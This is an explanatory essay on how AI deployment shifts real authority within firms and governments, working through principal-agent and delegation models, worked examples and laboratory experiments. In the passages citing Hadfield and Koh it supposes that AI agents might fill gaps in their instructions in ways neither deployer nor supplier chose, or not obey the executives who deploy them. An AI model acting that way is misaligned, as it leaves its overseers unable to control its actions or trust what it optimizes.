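# How AI deployment shifts real authority inside organizations and states

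## Formal authority, real authority and what AI changes

Often one person has the right to make a decision and another effectively controls it. Each spring, for example, the head of a city's roads department signs a list of streets that the city will resurface. An engineer has drawn up the list after months of inspecting pavement. The head has the undisputed right to add or remove any street, but has not seen the streets, has forty other papers to sign that week, and would probably make the list worse by changing it on a hunch. So the head signs, and the engineer has in effect decided where the money goes.

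Economists call the head's right to make or overrule the decision *formal authority*, and the engineer's effective control over it *real authority*. Aghion and Tirole (1997) define the terms this way in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, and find the same gap at every level of a large company. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. A country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Approving a proposal without the knowledge needed to judge it is called *rubber-stamping*, and it can be rational, because a superior who knows little and overrules anyway may choose something worse. Sometimes a superior has no time left to learn enough to judge. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who get involved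 only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it.

AI systems now gather information, draft recommendations and carry out work inside companies and government offices. Any of these uses can move real authority from one person to another without changing anyone's title or who signs off on decisions. If enough real authority moves to the same people, the result is *power concentration*, in which a few people control many consequential decisions and others cannot effectively check them.

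### Weber's officials and Simon's secretary

The idea that knowledge can outweigh rank is older than the economic work on authority. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), the sociologist Max Weber likened a political master facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this held whether the master was an absolute monarch, a parliament or a whole people with the right to remove officials. He added that officials widen the gap by keeping what they know secret. In one of his examples, Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees abolishing serfdom, and the administration ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur.

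Weber also saw officialdom as an instrument of power for whoever controls it. An invading army has only to replace the top officials, and the offices go on working. Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, but after he resigned, he was surprised to see them carry on unperturbed. So officials' knowledge gives them a say in what a ruler can do, but they will serve the next ruler too. Weber also didn't think that being indispensable was enough to make anyone powerful, since slaves were indispensable wherever slave labor prevailed. Presumably indispensable people gain power only if they can withhold something, and slaves could withhold very little.

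Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, started from the subordinate's consent. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon 1951) distinguishes a sales contract, which fixes the task in advance, from an employment contract, which lets the employer choose the task later. In the definition that Aghion and Tirole quote from that paper, a boss has authority over a worker when the worker permits the boss to select what the worker does, and the worker permits this only within an "area of acceptance". Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture gives the example of a secretary. When hiring, the employer does not know which letters will need typing, and the secretary hardly minds which they are, so leaving the choice until later helps the employer a great deal with little disadvantage to the secretary.

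It also leaves the employee exposed, because an employer who can choose the task may choose an unpleasant one. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, studied this problem with a laboratory game played for money. The player acting as employer could offer a contract for one fixed task, or an employment contract that let them pick among three tasks after learning which of two conditions held. One task always brought the employer the most revenue but cost the worker 130 points. It left the pair with a joint surplus of 60 or 100 points, compared with 160 from the efficient task.

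In 98.2 percent of employment offers, employers announced that they would not impose the costly task. When players could not recognize each other from round to round, employers imposed it about half the time anyway. Workers grew wary, and employment contracts settled at about 40 percent of all contracts. In a second version, players could recognize each other, so workers could leave employers who had behaved badly. Abuse became much rarer, and the share of employment contracts rose to more than 80 percent.

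The stakes were small, with about eleven Swiss francs to divide in the best possible deal. The percentages will not carry over to a ministry or a car plant, but the mechanism plausibly will. Employers showed restraint because they needed the worker to come back, and that reason weakens if a machine can do the work.

### What contracts and instructions leave open

Economists use the same few terms for all these relationships. A *principal* is the party for whom someone else acts, such as an owner, a chief executive, a minister or a ruler. The person who acts is the *agent*, and software that acts is an *AI agent*. *Intermediaries*, such as middle managers, supervisors and senior officials, pass information and orders between the top and the front line. An agent's or intermediary's *informational advantage* is whatever they know that the principal does not know and cannot easily learn, such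 as what the engineer learned from months on the pavement.

The more the principal and the agent want the same thing, the less the advantage should worry the principal. *Congruence* measures this agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the list the head of the roads department would choose with full knowledge is worth 100 to the head, and the engineer's favorite list is worth 80 to the head on average. Congruence is then 0.8, and the head loses fairly little by signing the engineer's list. At 0.2, the head would have good reason to inspect the streets. Aghion and Tirole point out that principals can try to raise congruence through recruitment, training, career paths and rules that narrow what the agent may do.

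*Delegation* goes further than habitually signing off, because the principal gives up the right to overrule. Company directors hold wide powers of this kind, and shareholders keep the formal right to decide only certain matters, including mergers and the election of directors. In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation leads the agent to take more initiative, but the principal loses some control.

Contracts divide up these rights, but never completely. One important purpose of a contract, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains, is to regulate future actions, and nobody can foresee all of those. Real contracts are therefore *incomplete*, with some parts vague and others missing. The right to decide whatever a contract leaves open is called *residual control*. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart tied it to ownership. If a bakery's agreement with a delivery firm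 does not mention Sundays, whoever owns the vans decides whether they run that day. In employment, the employer has much of the residual control. Under German law, for example, the employer may determine the content, place and time of work, within equitable discretion, unless the labor contract, a collective agreement or a statute already does so.

Instructions to an AI system have the same kind of gaps. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the system's designer to a principal who cannot write a complete contract, and conclude that nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimizing. With the bakery and the vans, by contrast, everyone can at least find out who owns what. The *deployer*, meaning the organization or office that uses the AI and sets its instructions, fills some of the gaps. The *supplier*, which trains the model or provides access to it, fills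 others. The system itself may fill some gaps in a way that neither of them chose.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

An AI agent takes a general instruction, forms a plan and carries it out with little supervision. Hadfield and Koh use technology executive Mustafa Suleyman's example of an agent instructed to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

Over the past year AI agents have become much better at ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, data analysis and game development. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the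 best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest model passed on 41.3 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for its Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new model can also work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate AI agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

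The index leaves out much of what managers do, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, work whose results take time to show, and projects that require dealing with people. A score of 41.3 percent is therefore weak evidence on whether an AI agent could run a sales region or a tax office, where much of the job is persuading people. But authority can shift long before AI can do anyone's whole job. A system that writes a decent overnight summary of every branch's reports may be enough to change whom head office needs to ask about the branches.

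### Four changes, seen from a regional manager's desk

A regional manager in a retail chain might oversee thirty stores. She has knowledge of the stores that head office lacks. She also knows more about pricing and staffing than most of her store managers, makes the larger decisions herself, and little happens in the region unless she sees to it. AI can inform her superiors, make her subordinates more expert, make decisions itself, or replace the people whose cooperation a superior relied on. Each affects a different part of her position.

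If a system gives head office nightly data on sales, staffing and complaints in all thirty stores, the manager's own reports lose much of their value. Head office can then overrule her on matters it used to sign off on, so real authority moves up.

If the store managers get an AI adviser instead, one that can explain how to price aging stock or plan for a holiday week, they stop calling her for advice. They bring proposals that she has no good grounds to refuse, and head office may give them the pricing decision outright. She again loses authority, but this time it moves down to the store managers.

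The chain might also let an AI system set the prices and weekly rotas, with the regional manager approving them. Her formal authority would not change, but in practice she would be in the same position as the head of the roads department, except that she would have no engineer to call. Real authority would move to the system and to anyone who can change its instructions, who may work at head office or outside the company.

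Replacing her cooperation is different, because it can happen even when a human at the top makes every decision. Suppose head office orders all stores to cut staff before Christmas, and she thinks the order foolish. She can argue, delay, apply it loosely or resign, and head office has to consider that before giving the order. If AI agents draw up the schedules, send the notices and check that the stores comply, the order goes through without her. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, while a designer could in principle build AI agents that never shirk, and that this might remove one of the old limits on how large a firm can grow. They also have doubts about what such systems are optimizing, so a ruler or chief executive who replaces reluctant people with AI agents will not necessarily be obeyed.

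A chain could make all four changes in the same year, and they would partly cancel out. Even a single tool can strengthen different people, so knowing what the software can do is not enough to predict who gains authority. The nightly reading of the stores strengthens head office if only head office receives it, the regional manager if she gets it first, and the store managers if it lets them show that the targets were unrealistic.

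The central question is whether real authority passes to whoever controls the AI and, if it does, who that is. In the retail chain, it could be the chief executive who bought the system, the analyst who writes its instructions, or the supplier that trained the model and can update it, since each controls part of it. But a chief executive who owns the system and cannot judge its output may be rubber-stamping it, just as the head of the roads department rubber-stamps a list, though the author is different.

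## How cheaper information for the superior changes who decides

Suppose the roads department mounts cameras on its garbage trucks, and software turns the footage into a condition score for every street in the city. The head of the department can now check the engineer's list in an afternoon and will sometimes change it, so real authority has moved up to the head. But if the head is likely to redo the list, the engineer has less reason to spend months inspecting pavement, and next year's list may be worse. Whether the city gets better roads depends on whether the head's new information makes up for what the engineer no longer learns.

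Aghion and Tirole built their model around this trade-off. It is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How the model works

A principal (she) hires an agent (he) to look for a project. They can carry out at most one of at least three candidates, which all look the same until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that neither party would choose a project blindly.

If the principal's favorite project goes ahead, she gets B. If the agent's favorite goes ahead, he gets b, which might mean better career prospects, new skills or simply less work. On average, the agent's favorite is worth αB to the principal, and the principal's favorite is worth βb to the agent. The parameters α and β measure congruence, or how well each party's favorite serves the other. In the basic version, the agent earns a fixed wage and does not respond to financial incentives.

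The principal and the agent first settle who has formal authority. Each then investigates the projects privately and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal chooses her probability E of becoming informed, at a cost C(E), and the agent chooses his probability e, at a cost k(e). The party without formal authority then makes a suggestion, and the party with formal authority picks a project or does nothing.

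Suppose the principal has kept formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her favorite project and does not need the agent's advice. If she is not, she approves his suggestion. It may not be her favorite, but it is worth αB to her on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. (If one project would lose her money and the agent can prove which, she can do a little better by withholding approval until he does.) An agent who has learned nothing admits it, because a random project could hurt him too. The agent therefore has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

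The two parties' expected payoffs are:

Principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − C(E)

Agent: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − k(e)

Each investigates up to the point where slightly better odds of being informed are worth just what they cost. Writing C′ and k′ for the cost of that last small step, the conditions are:

(1 − α·e)·B = C′(E)

(1 − E)·b = k′(e)

The first condition implies that the principal investigates more when more is at stake, when congruence is low, or when she expects the agent to find little. The second implies that the agent loses initiative as the principal becomes more likely to be informed. His discoveries matter only when she is ignorant, so he gains less from effort and makes less of it.

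Aghion and Tirole note that better detection makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what is wrong, as with embezzlement and tax cheating. Their own model instead concerns decisions where nobody knows the right answer beforehand and someone has to find it.

### The same decision at falling costs

Let B = b = 1 and α = β = 0.6, with costs of cE²/2 for the principal and e²/2 for the agent. A fall in c can represent an AI system that makes it easier for the principal to find things out. The two conditions become 1 − 0.6e = cE and e = 1 − E, which together give E = 0.4/(c − 0.6).

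| Principal's cost c | Principal informed, E | Agent informed, e | Agent's real authority, (1 − E)e | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.510 |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |

The agent's real authority falls with each row of the table, as expected. The principal's payoff also falls at first, by 0.047 when better technology lowers c from 4 to 2. She gains 0.168 from being informed more often, but loses 0.161 because the agent less often supplies a project when she needs one, and 0.054 because she spends more on investigating, even though each step is cheaper.

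The superior would do better to investigate less, but she can't easily hold herself to that. When she decides how much to investigate, she takes the agent's effort as given, so more information is worth having. If she could commit to knowing nothing, the agent would find a project every time and she would get a payoff of 0.6.

Delegation is a way to make that commitment. In this example, it gives her exactly 0.6 whenever c is above 0.6, because an agent whom nobody can overrule learns everything and she stops investigating. She should therefore delegate the decision while c is above 0.8 and take it back once c falls below that. If the agent could sometimes impose something disastrous, she may not be able to delegate, and then she has to accept the dip.

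The superior's payoff is lowest, at 0.467, when c is 1.2. By then the agent contributes so little that losing the rest of that contribution hardly matters, and further improvements in technology help her. At c = 0.5 she gets 0.75, far more than she started with.

The agent's complete loss of authority at c = 1 depends on the quadratic costs, which keep the marginal cost of certainty finite and so permit a corner solution, with E at 1 and e at 0. Aghion and Tirole assume that this marginal cost is infinite, so in their version the agent always keeps some initiative. With the quadratic costs, the dip in the principal's payoff disappears if α is one-third or less, since a principal who gets that little from the agent's choices loses little without them. In general, lower investigation costs can raise or lower her payoff.

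Some information arrives without anyone investigating, like the nightly sales figures in the retail chain. That spares the principal the effort of looking, but the agent still tries less hard. Even if the information in the example were free, the principal would get less than 0.6 until her chance of being informed passed one-third. But Aghion and Tirole advise her to keep the decisions she already knows very well from experience.

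If the example generalizes, a mediocre AI system is more dangerous to an organization than a very good one, and it does the most damage where subordinates were already choosing fairly well. A department head who gets cameras that spot a quarter of the bad streets could easily lose more of the engineer's contribution than the cameras add.

Such losses would be hard to see from outside. Suppose α is the chance that the two parties have the same favorite. The principal then overrules the agent's proposal in about 4 percent of cases when c is 4 and 8 percent when c is 2. When c is 1 she never overrules him, because he has stopped proposing anything. So if a boss never overrules her staff, they may be running the office or they may have stopped making proposals. Aghion and Tirole warn about this kind of self-censorship, and suggest also looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom outsiders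 try to win over.

### Overload, urgency and restraint

Superiors often rubber-stamp decisions for reasons other than the difficulty of a case. Aghion and Tirole list several, and one can reason from their model about which of these AI would weaken.

A superior can become overloaded because she divides her attention among her subordinates. With quadratic costs, the scrutiny each one gets depends on c times the number of subordinates. Halving c with AI therefore raises scrutiny if that number stays the same, but if the organization doubles the number of people each manager supervises, each subordinate keeps as much real authority as before.

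Some of that overload is useful. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when it gives a superior more subordinates than she can comfortably handle, so many that the last one would lose the firm money if nobody's behavior changed. The firm benefits because everyone knows she is too busy to interfere. In principle, she could get the same result by promising to spend less time supervising, but nobody would believe her. AI that frees up her time makes it harder for her subordinates to count on being left alone.

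Urgency gives a superior more reason to approve a proposal without checking it, because each day of delay loses profit. Suppose congruence is 0.6 and a superior who investigates a proposal has a 10 percent chance of fully understanding it on the first day. Waiting a day loses her 0.6 of a day's profit, but gives her a 10 percent chance of gaining the other 0.4 for every day the product has left to sell. Ignoring interest, she should wait only if the product will last more than 15 days. AI that doubles the speed of checking lowers that threshold to seven and a half days. But if her competitors use the same tools and products become obsolete twice as fast, she has no more reason to check than before. A subordinate may also be tempted to create urgency by submitting a project late if the boss would dislike it, although the lateness might make her suspicious.

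A superior who deals with one subordinate after another can also build a reputation for intervening only when a proposal would do real harm. In any single case she would gain by replacing a second-best proposal with her own favorite, but she deliberately holds back so that people will keep bringing her ideas. Such restraint is probably harder when a system shows her every second-best choice as it happens. Good records, though, would let subordinates check how often she intervenes, and a reputation is easier to keep if people can verify it. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

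Better measurement of results instead increases the subordinate's real authority. When a firm can tie his pay to profit, he searches harder and his superior has less reason to check on him. General Electric did something like this in the 1980s. It ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, with little attention from the corporate office, which was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to reward. The effect of an AI system therefore depends on what it measures. A system that evaluates proposals before anyone acts on them strengthens the superior, but one that measures results more accurately may give her a reason to leave the subordinate alone.

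### When subordinates keep quiet

Most systems that inform a superior need input from her subordinates, such as case notes, honest form entries, or the reasons behind a choice. Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would share knowledge that makes the superior's own investigation easier.

If the principal becomes informed, she picks her favorite, which is worth βb to the agent. If she stays ignorant, the agent gets his own favorite whenever he has found it, which is worth eb to him on average. So he withholds what he knows if e is greater than β. People who are good at their jobs and expect little from the boss's choices have the most reason to keep quiet.

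In the worked example, β is 0.6, and e is higher than that as long as c is above 1.6. An agent whose principal has a cost of 4 will therefore withhold small pieces of information that would lower her cost. Once her cost is below 1.6, he is so unlikely to get his own way that he would rather help her find a project he moderately likes. If a single large disclosure could take her cost from 4 to below about 1.19, he would make it, because he would avoid most of the searching and still do reasonably well out of her choice. Withholding should therefore be worst early on, when a new system has made the superior somewhat better informed but still depends on what her subordinates tell it.

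An agent with formal authority can't be overruled, so in the basic model he always gains from a better-informed principal, whose suggestion he can use if he finds nothing himself. Giving up the right to overrule may therefore improve the flow of information. It can also reduce that flow if the two largely agree and reporting takes some effort. In that case, a subordinate who trusts the boss may still write a report, while an agent with formal authority who already knows the answer does not bother.

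The source of the data therefore matters. The cameras on the garbage trucks will record cracked pavement whether or not the engineer cooperates with the department head. But if the software works from the engineer's own notes, the engineer could start writing less in them.

### Do people delegate when it pays?

In the worked example, the principal should delegate the decision across a wide range of costs. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game based on the same model. The 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, played for money.

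In each round, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and was worth 10 points to both. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favorite, one was the agent's, and the rest were worth nothing. A favorite card gave its owner 40 points and the other player either 20 or 35, depending on the version of the game. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or transfer it to the agent. Both then chose a probability of seeing every card, with higher probabilities costing more. The player without the right recommended a card, and the other player picked one. Players changed partners after each of the ten rounds.

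Much of the behavior in the experiment matched the model's predictions. Informed principals who had kept the right to decide always chose their own preferred option, and uninformed ones followed the agent's recommendation 94 percent of the time. Agents made less effort when the principal could overrule them, and the drop was bigger than predicted. In the version where delegation should have been most profitable, the model predicted that agents would choose a 55 percent probability of becoming informed with authority and 35 percent without it, but they chose 65 and 17 percent on average. Half of their choices without authority were zero, although the first five percentage points cost almost nothing.

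The principals' decisions about delegation fit the theory much less well. In the two versions where the agent's favorite paid the principal 35 points, she should always have delegated. Principals did so in only 35.5 percent of rounds in one version and 42.7 percent in the other. Those who delegated earned 30.4 and 44.5 percent more than those who did not. (In the two versions where they should never have delegated, they did so about 15 percent of the time.)

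The people who delegated may have been better players, so the difference in earnings could exaggerate what the others lost by not delegating. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how much effort they expected from the agent. By those estimates, principals who kept the right to decide would have done better to delegate in 68 percent of cases in one version of the experiment and 92 percent in the other. Practice helped only somewhat. In a 50-round game with an even larger reward for delegating, principals delegated 56.5 percent of the time over the last 25 rounds.

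The principals seem to have disliked being overruled, and after it happened they were less willing to delegate in the next round. In another version, a principal who delegated could learn nothing about the cards, so the agent could never overrule her. Principals delegated 67.1 percent of the time in that version, compared with 41.3 percent in a similar game where overruling was possible, even though delegating paid better in the latter. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to regret. A principal who knows the best card and sees the agent take a different one knows she could have had it.

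Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) retested that last comparison as one of 18 experiments in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, and 11 of the 18 produced a significant effect in the original direction. FORRT, an open-science group, lists this replication as a success in its database entry *The Lure of Authority*. The effects across all 18 averaged about two-thirds of their original size, so the true gap may well be smaller than 26 percentage points. The replication tested only the dislike of being overruled, not how far principals fall short of full delegation.

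Besides regret, people may keep decisions because they value control itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) measured this value in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Each principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate a decision. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive to her, and each amounts to a lottery with known odds and prizes. Later the principals put a price on the same lotteries, with no mention of delegation. They valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more on average, so they had been accepting a worse gamble to stay in charge.

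The premium people paid for control grew with the stakes, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of small sums. It also grew as the parties' interests became more closely aligned, so people paid the most for control when they needed it least. If executives and ministers behave similarly, they will use cheaper information to keep decisions they would do better to delegate.

### Handing decisions to AI

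People also seem to value control when they use AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiations between several parties, participants could use AI as an advisor, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. They favored the advisor, although it required more thought than the delegate, and those who preferred it said they valued feeling in control. The researchers call this a "control premium", an interpretation they formed after seeing the results. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covered tasks at work and in everyday life, many participants were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as a human stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

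Stated preferences are weaker evidence than the Zurich games, where keeping control cost people money. Still, they suggest that many users will keep the formal right to decide when AI does most of the work, whether or not they know enough to use that right well. Giving AI the formal right has a drawback too, because it can weaken workers' incentive to find things out, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recounts.

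### When a boss's attention helps

Apple's designers often said that Steve Jobs's constant interventions motivated them, although he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, use this case to challenge the usual result that a better-informed principal discourages the agent's effort. The principal's knowledge replaces the agent's in Aghion and Tirole's model, but in Orzach and Quist's model the agent looks for an idea, the principal investigates whether it is any good, and her investigation can make his search more valuable.

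Suppose 70 percent of an agent's ideas are worth 1 to both the agent and the principal, and the other 30 percent are worth -1 to both. If nobody checks, an idea is worth 0.4 to the agent on average. If the principal always checks and drops the bad ones, it is worth 0.7, so the agent has more reason to look for ideas. Now suppose the 30 percent that hurt the principal are worth 1 to the agent. An unchecked idea is then worth 1 to him and a checked one only 0.7, so checking discourages him. Checking encourages the agent only if the ideas that an informed principal rejects would, on average, have hurt him too.

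Delegation can backfire because the principal has less reason to investigate a decision that is no longer hers, and the agent loses a useful critic. Orzach and Quist find that principals intervene most in the situations where delegating would demotivate the agent.

The same software could have either effect in the roads department. If the head uses the camera data to point out a collapsed drain that the engineer missed, the engineer gets a better list and has reason to keep making good ones. If the head uses the data to draw up a separate list, the months the engineer spent inspecting the pavement are wasted. The worked example describes only the second use, so its dip is a warning about that use, not a forecast for every office that installs AI.

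Aghion and Tirole's model also assumes that a principal who learns anything learns the true worth of every project. In practice, a department head sees scores that someone designed, for streets that someone chose to include. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. By that reasoning, a head who overrules the engineer because of the scores may be exercising less authority than it appears. If the scores are wrong, the head may also be replacing a good list with a bad one.

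The model also has only two parties, and Aghion and Tirole left multi-layer hierarchies to later work. In most large organizations, the managers whom a better-informed head office can now overrule were there largely to keep it informed.

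## When intermediaries lose their informational advantage

Each autumn, a regional manager at a retail chain tells head office how many temporary staff her thirty stores need for the holidays. She knows this better than anyone, but she also wants more staff than head office would choose, because she hears the complaints about long lines. If she asks for 300 people, head office may suspect that 270 would do, and if she expects a cut, she has reason to ask for 330. Head office can keep discounting her requests, or it can let her decide and accept a few more staff than it wants. Software that gives head office its own rough estimate changes which option is better.

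### What a biased report can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender whose goals differ slightly from the decision maker's. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

A standard example shows why. The staffing level that head office would choose with full knowledge is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The manager always wants d more than that, where d is what economists call her *bias*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level chosen and the level that side wanted.

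Let d be 0.1. If head office believed her exact figures, she would add 0.1 to each of them, so head office can't believe them. She can credibly convey only whether the need is above or below 0.3. Head office responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the need is 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so she has no reason to misreport whether the need is above or below 0.3. The upper range is wider because she has a motive to overstate the need, so head office learns less when she reports "above".

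Head office loses 0.031 on average when it asks her and then decides itself. It would lose 0.083 if it decided without asking her. If it let her decide, it would lose only 0.01, because she would use everything she knows, though she would overshoot by 0.1 each time.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Delegation has the biggest relative advantage when the two nearly agree. For a small bias d, *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) puts the principal's loss at about d² from delegating and about d/3 from relying on advice, so when d is 0.01, the loss from advice is about 33 times as large. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually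 leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

### How good the software has to be

Suppose the chain's software places the need within an interval of length L, and the manager knows which interval. If head office decides alone, it picks the middle and loses L²/12 on average. If it lets her decide freely, it still loses d². Delegation is therefore better only while d is below L/√12. Asking her for advice doesn't change that limit, because her advice is informative only while d is below L/4, and delegation does better in that range anyway. With d at 0.1, head office takes the decision away from her once L falls below about 0.35.

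Head office's average loss when d is 0.1:

| Length of interval, L | Head office decides alone | It decides after asking her | She decides freely | She decides up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Head office can therefore take the decision from the manager even when its software is much less accurate than she is. At L = 0.3, she knows the exact number and head office knows only which third of the scale it lies in, but the software's estimate is not biased toward extra staff. A manager with half her bias would keep the decision until L fell to about 0.17, so the intermediaries who agree most with head office should keep their authority longest.

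The ceiling in the last column lets head office delegate the decision only partly. In this example the best ceiling is 0.1 below the top of the interval, and she can choose freely beneath it. Her authority then shrinks gradually as the software improves. The ceiling stops her from getting what she wants in 20 percent of cases when L is 1, in 67 percent when L is 0.3, and in all cases when L is 0.2, which leaves her no discretion.

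But head office has to accept any choice she makes under the ceiling, even when it can guess that she has overshot. Kolotilin and colleagues also study principals who can rule out options beforehand but can't promise to accept a recommendation from those that remain. A university, for instance, may commit to either granting tenure or letting a professor go, and still overrule the department's choice between the two. They find that even this weaker commitment makes the agent's reports more informative. Companies can make this commitment through software that prevents staff from trading some products at certain prices.

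### What people actually tell the boss

Dessein's case for delegation depends on the principal knowing the direction of the agent's bias. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that when the direction is uncertain, asking the agent for advice can work better than delegating. If an uninformed principal can only accept or reject a proposal, useful advice leads to the same outcome as delegation, according to *Accept or Reject*. A head office that only approves or refuses store closures may therefore have already given the manager the decision.

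People are also more honest than the theory predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), 466 participants in Amsterdam played a game for money. A worker knew which of four situations had occurred, and a manager, who did not, could choose among three projects. In three of the situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted, so their messages conveyed more information than predicted.

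When managers had to delegate, they gave workers less freedom as their interests became more likely to conflict. On average, they allowed 2.6 of the three projects when interests agreed 75 percent of the time, 1.9 at 60 percent and 1.7 at 40 percent. But when managers could choose between delegating and listening, their choice did not clearly depend on how often interests agreed, and many kept the decision.

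Brandts and Cooper (2025) studied a different laboratory game, in which players had to coordinate their actions and use each other's private information. Groups beat the safe outcome only when a manager chose the actions and everyone could chat freely. Players rarely lied under those conditions.

If intermediaries mostly tell the truth when asked, much of their informational advantage must come from knowledge that they cannot put into a report or that their superiors have no time to read. AI may weaken both barriers.

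### Hayek's argument and the cafe chain

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against having a planning board set prices and production targets for a whole economy. He said the board could never collect the knowledge it needed, because so much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. For example, one person knows about a half-empty truck and another about surplus stock. He concluded that decisions should stay with the people who have this knowledge.

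Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI undermines intermediaries' informational advantage in two ways. It makes more local knowledge *codifiable*, meaning that an organization can record it, pass it on and use it without the person who had it. Software can read old archives, learn from recordings of skilled people at work, as in customer support, and find patterns that no person had noticed. AI also lets head office take in far more information before each decision.

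The model has a head office and two local managers, say of two cafes in a chain. All three can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined the business. A manager who could earn something alone gets a larger share, and so has more reason to put in the effort.

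Suppose first that only the manager can have the local knowledge. Head office can't use her ovens without her, so owning them gives it no extra incentive, while losing them weakens hers. The cafes therefore earn more in total if the managers own the ovens, which is a version of Hayek's conclusion.

If AI makes the knowledge transferable, head office can own it along with the ovens. The answer then depends on λ and a. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office directs the cafes together. Local autonomy, a, is the share of her effort's value that she could realize without head office, from 0 to 1. Part of her reward for effort is the same whoever owns the cafe. The rest is proportional to λ/6 if head office owns it, and to 1/6 + a/2 if she does. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership when λ is above 1 + 3a, which is 1.6 if a is 0.2.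 Head office's own incentive is always stronger under central ownership, so above that threshold the cafes earn more in total if head office owns them.

If there are N cafes and head office can process information about only K of them, and the cafes are otherwise alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K)(1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafes, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cafes that head office can process, K | Threshold for λ when a = 0.2 | Threshold for λ when a = 0.6 |
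|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

If the center has capacity for only two of the ten cafes, central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model only when central direction makes a manager's effort more than six times as valuable, but an increase of about 25% is enough if the center has capacity for all ten.

The drop is this steep because the model makes a harsh assumption, that a cafe head office owns but cannot process contributes nothing when head office and that cafe's manager work as a pair. If such a cafe instead carried on without the benefits of coordination, the condition would be λ > 1 + (N/K) · a(N + 1)/(N − 1). For a = 0.2, the thresholds would then be 2.2, 1.5 and 1.2, so more capacity would still favor the center, but much less strongly. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better below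 these thresholds, especially where head office's own effort matters a lot.

However, in the model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008), leaving decisions to division managers can be better than centralizing them, even when coordination is extremely important. The managers are self-interested and hold private information. The more their decisions have to fit together, the better they communicate with each other and the worse they communicate with head office. AI weakens this case for decentralization if it gets the information from a source other than the managers' reports.

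### Owning a store and running it

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, ownership means residual control over assets such as ovens, and it matters because it determines what each party could do without the others. It doesn't determine who decides what a cafe bakes. A chain that owns every oven can still leave the menu to its cafe managers, and a franchisor can dictate the menu by contract without owning any ovens. So even if AI makes central ownership more efficient, real authority may stay with the cafe's managers.

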